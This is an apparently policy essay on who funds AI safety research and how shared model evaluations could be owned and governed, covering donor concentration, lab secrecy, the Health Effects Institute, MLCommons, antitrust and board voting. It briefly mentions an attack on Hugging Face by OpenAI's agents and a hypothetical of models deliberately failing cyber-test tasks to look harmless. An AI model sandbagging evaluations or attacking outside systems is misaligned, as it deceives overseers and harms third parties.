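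The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the program, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation chose those areas. Its plans include support for "independent institutions to evaluate model safety", so a major shareholder in OpenAI could end up paying the organizations that test OpenAI's models. The Foundation has promised $25 billion to AI resilience and medical research together, which could eventually make it a larger funder of safety work than Coefficient Giving.

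Labs also fund researchers directly. OpenAI once ran a Superalignment Fellowship that gave graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs, and put them in an online group with OpenAI researchers. In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. Those are good terms, but they don't protect the choice of research questions.

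A lab can also let someone else choose which projects its money funds. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to a program that helps mathematicians deal with AI, including by examining results that OpenAI had recently published. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians Navigate*, the Simons Foundation, a long-standing funder of mathematics, will award the money, partly through an open call. The labs will still supply the models and computing.

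The AI Safety Fund shows that such an arrangement can fail when the outside administrator closes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors and a little over $10 million. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, handed out the money with the help of a committee. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that the committee included company representatives, outside experts and grant specialists. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, has managed the fund directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

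In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The calls had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research and SecureBio, which both test OpenAI's models, among the winners. Nothing suggests that the Forum picked them for their leniency. But the founders had put an independent body between the labs and the grantees, and apparently had no plan to replace it. A founding agreement could name a successor to such a body.

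### Following a grant through the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. The project has published more about its process than most funders. Its first round gave out £27 million, about a fifth of which (£5.6 million) came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it, as do several governments and charities.

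Interested parties can influence a funding program before anyone applies, through its advisers and its published criteria. The expert advisers who guide UK AISI's research focus include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero later won a grant. A separate panel judged the full applications, so these ties don't show that either man influenced who got money. Requiring advisers to declare such interests beside each award would take little effort. UK AISI's *How to apply* asks applicants to consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs", and that fit is harder to show for a team whose work suggests that the industry should stop doing something.

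UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 invitations to submit a full proposal and 60 awards. About 94% of the rejections therefore came in the first stage, for which the timetable allowed one week. A list of the topics rejected at that stage, without applicants' names, would be enough to show most of what the fund passed over.

The shortlisted teams then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the fund. This help is useful, but the sponsor could also steer a project toward the fund's preferences. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* partly addresses this by excluding sponsors from the panel that judges the final proposals. It also lets each funder score the applications by its own criteria.

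OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its money didn't influence the selection process. That is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI described its contribution as paying for more projects that had already passed expert review. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, however, had backed the fund from the start, so they could have used the funders' right to score projects. UK AISI could show whether companies influenced selection by publishing how often a company's score changed a decision.

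The winners may receive cloud computing and credits for commercial AI models as well as cash. Cloud computing leaves a team fairly free to study what it likes, but a team that needs a lab's unreleased model, or wants to look inside one, can study only what the lab permits. UK AISI uses a standard agreement that it won't negotiate, but other funders in the coalition may set their own terms, so two teams in the same round could have different rights to publish.

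The fund pays monthly in arrears, after each team has reported on its milestones, which is awkward for a small group without savings. Renewal is even less certain. UK AISI had said that another round would open in the summer of 2026, but by August its *The Alignment Project* called a similar program that year unlikely. The 60 teams will need other money when their grants run out, and well before then some will start thinking about what the remaining donors like.

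Coefficient Giving's staff often reshape the proposals they receive, according to a May 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Increasingly, they also identify a gap, recruit someone to fill it and help that person set up an organization. Coefficient Giving closed one open call for proposals to free up staff for this work. The projects it wanted to create included more specialized outside auditors, so a single donor helps decide which evaluators exist. A new employee there could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year.

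### How much of the field depends on one donor

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay from 2026, claims that Coefficient Giving provides 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety. The essay bases this on about $336 million since 2017, but elsewhere gives the same figure as the donor's total for all causes since 2011. The figure is too low to be a current total for either. Coefficient Giving committed more than that to AI safety in 2025 alone, and Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says it directed over $1 billion to all its causes that year.

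Donor concentration seems to be higher than the critics say. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders whose estimated giving in 2025 totals about $554 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of that, or 72%. If Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million is used instead, its share is still about 70%. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 56%, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give much more.

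These numbers are rough. The bulletin double-counts some money that passes from one funder to another, and it leaves out government programs and the labs' own research budgets, so Coefficient Giving's share of all safety research funding must be smaller than the bulletin's figures suggest. For a nonprofit that can't work inside a lab and doesn't want a lab's money, the higher share is a closer estimate of how much of the available funding comes from Coefficient Giving.

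Counting donors can also make a field's funding look more varied than it is. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that the organization's staff advise over 20 other people who give significant sums to AI safety. If those donors all follow the advice, the same staff are in effect choosing what they fund.

Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, shows how a safety organization can come to depend on a large funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's yearly revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The essay treats this as a sign of fragility, but such drops can be an accounting effect, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Redwood kept working in 2024 by spending $2.9 million from its reserves. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70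 million for Redwood over two years, or at least 12 times as much per year as it spent in 2024. If Redwood expands to use this money, losing it would be harder to survive, and replacing it would take more than half of what Longview, the second-largest funder on the bulletin's list, directed in 2025.

New donors may not help as much as their number suggests. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large wave of donations depends on two AI companies going public. Ten donors who made their money from Anthropic shares could hold very different views and still all become poorer if the share price fell.

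One of the oldest small funds is closing. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its successor starts with about $1 million. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, is more than four times the old fund's lifetime total.

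### Whether donors should have this much power

The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power and deserves the same scrutiny as any other. Nobody can dismiss a foundation's donor, whereas voters can remove a minister and customers can leave a company. American donors also get tax deductions, so the public helps pay for decisions it has no vote in. Reich's argument is about philanthropy in general, but it fits AI safety research, where a few dozen people allocate most of the independent funding.

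Reich also offers one of the better defenses of foundations. Governments avoid projects that may embarrass them at the next election, and companies avoid projects that may never make a profit. Foundations face neither pressure, so they can try unusual ideas over a long period and leave the public to adopt the ones that work.

Coefficient Giving cites its support for Redwood's early research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. UK AISI now works on the subject too. Coefficient Giving also funded Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that evaluators now use to test models before release. The donor chose these examples itself, and nobody can know exactly how the field would have developed over the last ten years without it. Still, few governments were interested in those years and it is hard to see who else would have paid, so the field would almost certainly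 have been smaller without this money.

But the argument from experiment works best when many donors try different approaches. If one donor provides 70% of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for such work. Coefficient Giving's admission supports having several funders, even though that would reduce its own influence.

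Some work doesn't fit the main donor's tastes or position. Coefficient Giving says that certain conservative policy groups may be a poor match for Good Ventures. A forum post from around the end of 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, puts most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, in the same category. The donor may have judged correctly that the work wasn't worth the money, so a refusal doesn't prove a blind spot. But a rejected team has few places to get a second opinion. Coefficient Giving turned down one start-up's request for $1 million, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes its founder as saying there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He has an obvious reason to be annoyed, but the bulletin's figures roughly support his claim.

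Reich's complaint and the defense can both be right. Coefficient Giving could publish its reasons for refusing large requests, with the applicant's consent, and hand part of its budget to people who don't share its views. Requiring it to put every unusual grant to a public vote would be a poor remedy, because that would remove its main advantage over a government.

### Safety findings that labs keep to themselves

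Donors fund only part of the research. OpenAI points out that labs are uniquely placed to do work that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders therefore depend on the labs to publish the results of that work.

Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. A paper on how to break a safeguard also shows attackers how to do it, and work that makes a model safer may make a rival's model more useful. Labs also have worse reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity when a result makes their own product look unsafe. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Such a delay is easy to defend for a commercial method, but much harder to defend for a warning about a flaw that other labs' models may share.

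Sharing findings can save labs more money than it costs. Suppose that Lab C finds that models can deliberately fail the cyber test's tasks to appear harmless. Writing this up would cost Lab C $50,000 but save the other four labs $2 million, because each would otherwise have to spend $500,000 to discover it independently. Lab C would get none of that saving and might lose an advantage over its rivals. This is another free-rider problem, which a fund could solve cheaply by paying for the write-up.

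When labs don't publish their failures, the results they do publish also become misleading. Suppose all five labs test a useless safeguard, and each has a 5% chance of a falsely encouraging result. There is a 23% chance that at least one lab will get one. If exactly one does, and only successes are published, everyone else will read one positive paper without knowing about the four failures.

Legal departments may approve a private exchange of sensitive findings between labs more readily than a public paper, but a private exchange leaves out the academics and officials who might act on a finding that embarrasses all the labs. The Frontier Model Forum's members have such an agreement for exchanging safety information, and because its full text isn't public, outsiders can't tell how well it works. OpenAI and Anthropic did better in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's public models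 and published what they found.

One compromise would be a register, kept outside the labs, of every completed safety study above a certain size. Each entry would give the study's question and date, and the lab would have, for example, six months to publish the study or give the registrar a reason for not publishing. This would let people count the registered studies that were never published, though it couldn't force a lab to start a study that might embarrass it or to be honest about when it had finished one.

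### The Health Effects Institute

Air-pollution research has had a similar problem for much longer. In the late 1970s American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about how harmful exhaust fumes were, and neither trusted the studies the other paid for. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute and agreed to share its core costs about equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

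An independent board appoints two committees of scientists. The Research Committee develops the calls for proposals, chooses the teams and supervises their work. The Review Committee examines each finished report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the report. The reviewers play no part in choosing or supervising the studies, which helps because people who have chosen a project and supervised it for three years naturally want it to succeed.

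The institute publishes its studies whether or not they find harm, and it doesn't recommend policies. Its sponsors can comment on its research plans, but they have opposing interests, so a carmaker that wanted to drop an awkward subject would have to persuade the EPA as well as the scientists.

The institute's best-known test involved a study it hadn't funded. In 1993 a Harvard-led team published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the team found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this work when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

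The institute chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against original records and repeated the calculations, then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out. It did the same for a much larger study that used American Cancer Society data. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28% between the cities, very close to the original 26%. It also found some complications: the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and in the larger study sulfur dioxide was also associated with deaths. A panel from the review side, separate from Krewski's team, then assessed the reanalysis.

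This design gave critics a real check without exposing anyone's medical records. But opponents of the EPA's rules went on demanding the data for another two decades, and no committee could settle how much money cleaner air was worth.

The same method could work for a disputed finding from an embedded evaluator. A second team would examine the confidential records inside the lab and publish its conclusions but not the records. The team would have to work faster than the reanalysis, which took about three years, because a lab would replace its model several times in that period. The lab would also have to preserve the records and agree in advance to let the second team in.

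The institute's funding may be harder to copy. The carmakers faced regulation anyway, so they gained from evidence the regulator would accept. AI labs face few binding rules so far, so they have less to gain. In the invented example, the labs and a government could each pay half of the $3 million research fund. An official who had seen police records of phishing would then have a reason to object to the narrow call before it went out. But if the government withdrew, the fund would lose half its budget and, without reserves, would have to abandon projects midway.

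### What other remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in the invented example | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | More applications and reports for every team | Donors who rely on the same advisers or the same companies' shares |
| Peer review | About 150 days of experts' time, with three half-day reviews for each of 100 proposals | Questions that the call left out, and tastes that the reviewers share |
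| Part-lottery | Some weaker projects win | Proposals that nobody submitted |
| Endowment | $75 million at the start, for $3 million a year at a 4% return after inflation | Trustees with a narrow agenda of their own |
| Replication budget | $300,000 a year, or two fewer new grants | Studies that nobody ran in the first place |
| Reserved share for outsiders' topics | $600,000 a year, or four grants on topics the funders didn't choose | Bias among the outsiders |

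Having several funders is the most natural protection against one of them setting the agenda, but keeping them separate takes some effort. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a grantee limits its main donor to a share *s* of the budget, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from that donor. With a limit of one half, each outside dollar lets it accept one more from the main donor. A grantee with such a limit needs reserves, because when a small donor leaves, it may also have to accept less from its main donor and so lose twice the size of the small donor's gift.

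Peer review is good at catching bad methods, but in a small field the reviewers have often trained together, worked for the same few organizations and taken money from the same donor. A partial lottery reduces the influence of their shared preferences. Reviewers reject unsound proposals, fund the few that are clearly best and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used random selection for one of its grant schemes. A lottery would save reviewers from inventing fine distinctions, but it wouldn't help teams that never applied.

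An endowment frees its recipients from having to please a donor every year, but it also prevents the donor from ending support for work that has become useless. This is a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A fund with a fixed life of perhaps ten years would be cheaper than a permanent endowment and would limit the damage from a bad choice of trustees.

Only the reserved share deals directly with the call for proposals. Hospitals, banks and police forces affected by hacking could choose the topics for a fifth of the fund. If the fund also spent $300,000 a year on replication and $200,000 on a separate review committee, it could afford 16 grants instead of 20. Losing four grants is hard to justify for a small fund in a crowded field, where a team studying phishing can take its proposal to another funder. It is easier to justify for a fund that provides most of the field's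 money, because the topics it leaves out may get no funding at all.

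## Choosing who owns a shared evaluation and makes its rules

A research fund can give outsiders part of its budget and let them choose their own topics. A shared test is harder to divide because everyone who relies on it needs the same tasks and scoring, so someone has to decide what those are. But different organizations can hold different rights over the same test. For example, OpenAI owned most of the FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results.

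### Seven rights to assign

| Right | In the invented cyber test | What Lab A could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the test on a model | Make rivals wait until after their launch dates |
| Change | Add, rewrite or drop tasks | Leave out phishing |
| See secret items | Read the tasks and their solutions | Train its model on them |
| Set scores | Decide what counts as success, and which score calls for extra safeguards | Raise the limit from 35% to 45% when its own model reaches 40% |
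| Admit members | Decide which labs can take part, and on what terms | Keep out a new competitor |
| Retire | Stop using the test | Scrap it just before its next model is due |
| Copy and leave | Take the tasks and start another version | Walk off with the tasks it paid for |

Lab A could skew the test with only one or two of these rights. If it can change the tasks, it can remove the phishing tasks even when a neutral body sets the scores. Very few people should have the right to see secret items, mainly the staff who write and run the tasks and an inspector. Funders and board members don't need this access to do their jobs.

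Users of open software are protected from an owner's bad decisions because they can copy the code and take it elsewhere. Labs that share a secret test have to give up this right, because every extra copy could leak and a lab that left with the tasks could train on them. A test that nobody can rerun or replace needs stronger checks anyway, and one of those checks is the choice of who makes its rules.

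### Six kinds of owner

| Owner | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A lab | Has the money and expertise to start at once | Controls the test of its own product |
| An industry association | Rivals can pool what they know | The members share an interest in lenient rules |
| A consortium with paying members | Wider expertise and regular fees | Those who can't pay or vote have little say |
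| An independent nonprofit | Can limit the payers' seats or keep them off the board | Still needs the payers' money and models |
| A public institute | Answers to an elected government and can handle classified information | Its budget and leaders can change with the government |
| An international body | Several countries may accept its results | Takes a long time to set up |

A lab can reasonably own open testing software, since others can inspect and change the code, but it is the worst owner for a secret test of dangerous abilities. An independent nonprofit looks better for that, though nonprofit boards often choose their own successors, so a small group with similar views can stay in control for decades. The nonprofit's charter should therefore specify who appoints each director.

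### How the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons are governed

The labs already have an industry association that could own the cyber test, the Frontier Model Forum. It was founded in 2023 and has the US tax status of a business association. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it doesn't lobby, its member firms fund it through fees, and an operating board of their representatives oversees its executive director. The description of its governance doesn't give the number of board seats, the voting rule or the size of the fees. It also doesn't mention a veto, so an outsider can't tell whether one company could block a decision.

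*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must show it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, meaning models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A university or hospital can't meet that condition, so it can't get a seat by joining.

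The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments gives a sensible description of its members' current practices but doesn't set standards for them. It leaves developers to choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, and adds that outside assessments can't replace a lab's internal safety work. If the Forum ran the cyber test on the same basis, Lab E could wait until after release to test its model.

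MLCommons is a much broader consortium, with more than 125 members. Its best-known benchmarks, MLPerf, measure how fast computers train and run AI models. MLCommons' *Get Involved* sets out who pays and who votes.

| Member | Joining fee | Yearly fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
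| University faculty member | None | None | Yes |
| Nonprofit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Nonprofit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |

MLCommons charged large companies $75,000 a year in November 2024 and has since raised its fees. Individuals and organizations with fewer than ten people can join free as observers if the board approves. A government institute with 200 employees would pay as much as a chip start-up of the same size but would have no vote, while one professor can vote without paying.

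Representatives of voting members can chair working groups, run for the board and vote in its elections, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. In December 2025, MLCommons' *Leadership* listed ten board members: eight who worked for companies, including Google, Nvidia, Intel and Alibaba, one Harvard professor and one MLCommons employee. Letting academics vote for free evidently hadn't given them many seats, perhaps because companies can pay engineers to work on a consortium and universities usually can't.

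The membership terms don't mention a veto, but in slides from its founding, MLCommons said it would "favor grudging consensus over 51/49 votes", especially for big decisions. Consensus suits a test of computer speed, because a chipmaker that thinks the rules are unfair may refuse to submit its chips. In the cyber test, though, consensus would let each lab hold up a decision by continuing to object, which is close to a veto.

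Fees on this scale wouldn't pay for the cyber test either. Raising $10 million a year at $90,000 each would take 112 large companies, and the example has five labs. The fees could pay for the board, but the test would need a levy or another of the larger funding sources.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which has published database benchmarks since the late 1980s, gives its members more equal power. Under TPC's *Bylaws v2.11.0*, every member appoints one director. If five members ask in writing whether an applicant is eligible, the board must consider the question and decide it by a majority of the directors present. Equal seats stop the largest company from dominating, but they also let existing members judge whether a new competitor may join.

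### Which parts to give to a public body

A public institute can protect the public without owning the whole test. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divide an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, ranging from aircraft certification to the accounts of public companies.

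Public bodies did more work where the information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to check, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. They also tended to do more in industries with few companies. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the government only oversees them.

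Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that look at a model's internal workings. They would have private evaluators, under public oversight, do more of the other work, including tests that use only a model's answers and audits of a lab's management and security. Even so, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

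The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure which divisions work best. That matters because a regime with a lot of public involvement can still depend on the manufacturer at a crucial point. In aviation, for example, the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

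*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at who should write the tests. A government institute could write a test alone, write it with hired experts, give grants to outside teams, or leave it to the AI companies. Thurnherr and colleagues would first work out which of these options are workable, then decide which of those to use.

Whether an organization can do it depends on several things:

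- knowledge of the risk, such as how hackers break into a network;
- skill in testing AI models;
- clearance to see any classified information;
- enough access to the models;
- enough money.

Who should write the test depends on how quickly each candidate could write it, how independent they are, and how easily a public body could detect a bad test. Speed matters more if serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, while independence matters more if the possible harm is great. A company with a conflict of interest is a more acceptable author if others can verify its work.

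One example from Thurnherr and colleagues, similar to the cyber test, is an evaluation of how far a model could help a hacker, using only the model's answers. Much of the necessary information isn't classified, and many people outside government understand the subject, so they conclude that public bodies should fund several outside teams and perhaps also require AI companies to write some tests that others can verify. They would have government write a test of detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because its writers might need classified data and deep access to the model.

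These criteria can conflict. The lab whose model is being tested may be able to write an urgent test fastest, and the memo doesn't say how to weigh speed against independence. Several of its 15 contributors also worked for organizations with a stake in its conclusions, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their case for outside teams is still sound, partly because without such teams, budget cuts at a government institute could shut down a country's whole testing system.

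For the cyber test, a nonprofit could write and run the tasks, and a public institute could decide whether the score warrants extra safeguards. The institute would need to see both the score and the evidence behind it.

### The proposed international consortium

A national institute has little power over a lab in another country. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would connect labs, evaluators and governments, set standards quickly and advise regulators. A lab would apply to the consortium before training an advanced system. The consortium would then decide, mainly from the amount of computing planned, whether the system was at the frontier and needed the most cautious testing.

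The consortium could also assign the evaluators, so that a lab couldn't pick a lenient one. Each evaluator would be certified for particular risks and would recommend approving or rejecting the system. If half the evaluators wanted to study deception and none wanted to study phishing, the consortium could set the prices of evaluations to get the neglected risk covered. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also considered hiding the evaluators' identities from the labs, but doubted that this would work in such a small field.

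The proposal's most useful suggestion is to have active and passive members. Parties without a conflict of interest could be active members, who make decisions and write standards, while labs and others with a conflict could be passive members without those powers. The founding members would probably have to agree on the initial standards by consensus, so a lab with active membership could block them.

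Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a possible model. Its member states contribute in proportion to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Large contributors have sometimes sought influence to match their payments, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these attempts have mostly failed. Under the same rule, Lab A and Lab B would each have one vote in the cyber test, although Lab A pays six times as much.

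But a lab can withhold its model, whereas no member state can withhold the particles that CERN's scientists study. The proposal also leaves open who would pay the consortium and how the consortium would enforce its decisions. In 2026, the proposal is therefore more useful as a source of rules for a smaller body than as a plan for an international one.

### Ostrom's principles for a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who manage a shared resource themselves, without selling it to one owner or leaving it to the state. In one of her cases, fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, listed the good fishing spots and drew lots for them every September. They then moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. If someone took the wrong spot, the fisher whose turn it was would angrily confront them.

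In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom set out eight principles that long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to share. A 2010 review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 later studies and found good support for them. Those studies covered natural resources such as forests and irrigation water, so they can't show that the principles would work for a secret test, but each principle can still be applied to one.

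| Principle | What it would mean for the cyber test | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of the secret tasks and of everyone who may see them | Yes |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | A limit on runs, and fees that reflect each lab's size | Mostly |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Seats for hospitals, banks and others that hackers attack | Only if the charter reserves the seats |
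| Monitors who are users or answer to them | A log of every run, and an inspector who reads it | Monitoring does, but the inspector shouldn't answer to the labs |
| Penalties that grow with the offense | A warning, then fewer runs, then a public notice | For small breaches |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A ruling on a contested score within two weeks | Yes |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Legal permission for rival labs to cooperate | Partly, since the state should also be able to step in |
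| Layers of organization for larger systems | Specialist groups on phishing and malware under one board | Yes |

Graduated penalties are useful because most breaches will be minor. If a lab runs the test four times instead of the permitted three, a warning is enough, and a board that could only expel the lab would probably do nothing. Expulsion is the worst penalty in a fishery because the fisher loses a living, but a lab might welcome expulsion from a test that could delay its next product. The most severe penalty should therefore be a public statement that the lab broke the rules and has no valid score, or a report to a regulator if there is one.

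One leak ruins a secret task for good, whereas fishing depletes a stock gradually and the stock can recover. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of exposing the tasks. With 30 runs a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With 100 runs, it is about 63%. The board should limit the number of runs both to reduce this risk and to stop labs from picking their best score.

The fishers Ostrom studied were also the people who suffered when the fishing ground failed. But if the cyber test fails, a hospital may lose its records to hackers while the five labs lose very little. The labs could follow all eight of Ostrom's principles among themselves and still agree to leave phishing out of the test, so someone has to represent the hospital from the start.

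Researchers later adapted Ostrom's approach to information. Ostrom and Charlotte Hess edited *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), and the law professors Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg developed a framework in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014). The framework consists of questions for studying a case and doesn't list conditions for success. Researchers first ask about the background, including the law and history, and then what the shared resources are, who belongs to the community, what it wants, which rules it follows in practice, and who gains or loses from the result.

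The framework fits a test better in one respect, because people have to create knowledge before they can share it. Fish reproduce on their own, but the cyber test needs skilled people to write new tasks every year. Its rules therefore have to reward contributors as well as restrain users. Lab C might hand over its records of real break-ins if it gets credit for them and a promise that its rivals won't see its customers' names. Asking who loses also brings the hospital back into consideration, though the framework lets the researcher or the board decide how much say the hospital should get.

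### What antitrust law allows

The users of a commons must agree on rules, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Felstead says people inside frontier labs worry about this, and that the worry alone may deter them from working together on safety even if the legal risk is small. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators which kinds of cooperation are allowed. The two federal antitrust agencies had acknowledged in guidelines published in 2000 that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but they withdrew the guidelines in 2024.

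The main dangers Felstead identifies are agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide up a market, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Building a test together is very different from fixing prices. An agreement that all five labs will hold back any model that scores over 35% is riskier because it restricts what they sell, even if for a good reason. It would be safer if the test produced a score and each lab, or a regulator, decided separately how to respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the price-setting in their consortium might also need a legal exemption.

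Rules on admission and voting can also let companies swing a decision by recruiting new members. Around 1980 a maker of plastic pipes for electrical wiring wanted the US fire-safety association to approve them in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the largest steel-pipe maker immunity from an antitrust claim.

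The association had a rule for counting votes but no limit on how many members one side could recruit. A board with a fixed number of seats for each group avoids that weakness. Publishing the admission criteria and barring labs from voting on whether a rival can join would also help. The evaluator should keep each lab's unreleased scores and launch dates confidential from the other labs.

Congress has already reduced the risk for some joint research. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead suggests lawmakers could build on such frameworks. A broad exemption would be a mistake, since it could also protect five labs that agreed to keep a sixth out.

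Antitrust law is therefore another reason to put independent people in charge. If directors without ties to the labs choose the tasks, the decision looks less like a deal between competitors, and the labs have less chance to drop phishing tasks.

### A nine-seat board

In the invented example, the nonprofit that runs the cyber test gets a board of nine:

- three directors elected by the five labs, with one vote per lab;
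- two independent security researchers;
- two people from organizations that hackers attack, such as hospitals and banks;
- one person from a public AI institute;
- one person from the foundation that pays 30% of the budget.

Decisions need six of the board's nine votes, so any four directors can block a decision. In general, on a board with n seats where decisions need q votes, blocking takes n − q + 1 votes. The three lab directors can't pass a decision alone, and they can't block one that the other six support. A fourth seat would give the labs a veto.

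Three seats still give the labs a lot of influence if they vote together. One way to measure this influence is to assume that each of the other directors is equally likely to vote yes or no, then count how often the labs' votes decide the result.

| Lab seats | Can the labs pass a decision alone? | Can they block one alone? | How often their joint vote decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | 44% |
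| 3 | No | No | 64% |
| 4 | No | Yes | 81% |
| 5 | No | Yes | 94% |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 100% |

With three lab seats, each of the other six directors decides the result only about 17% of the time. Real directors don't vote at random, and the labs won't always agree, but the labs clearly have more power than a third of the seats suggests.

The labs may also gain a fourth vote without a fourth seat. If the foundation owns shares in Lab A, its director may share the labs' interests, and so may a security researcher who consults for Lab B. A vacancy has the same effect. If the hospital's representative resigns, only five directors are left outside the labs, and they can't reach six votes without a lab's vote. The charter should name a deputy for every independent seat and bar people with a financial interest in a lab from holding those seats.

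What happens when the board does nothing also matters a great deal. If new tasks need six votes, the three lab directors and one ally can block phishing tasks indefinitely. The charter could instead let the evaluator add tasks unless six directors object, so the same four people would need two more votes to block one. This gives the evaluator considerable freedom, but six directors could still remove a poorly chosen task.

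Raising the 35% limit is different because delaying it leaves the safeguards in place. It could require six votes with the labs' directors abstaining, so all the other directors would have to agree. Retiring the whole test could require six votes and published reasons, but the evaluator should be able to withdraw a leaked task the same day. These rules are only slightly more complicated than a single voting rule for every decision.

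### How money and access can defeat the votes

Suppose the other six directors outvote the labs and order new phishing tasks. If Lab A then gives notice and stops paying its $6 million a year, the board can still order the tasks but will have no money to write them.

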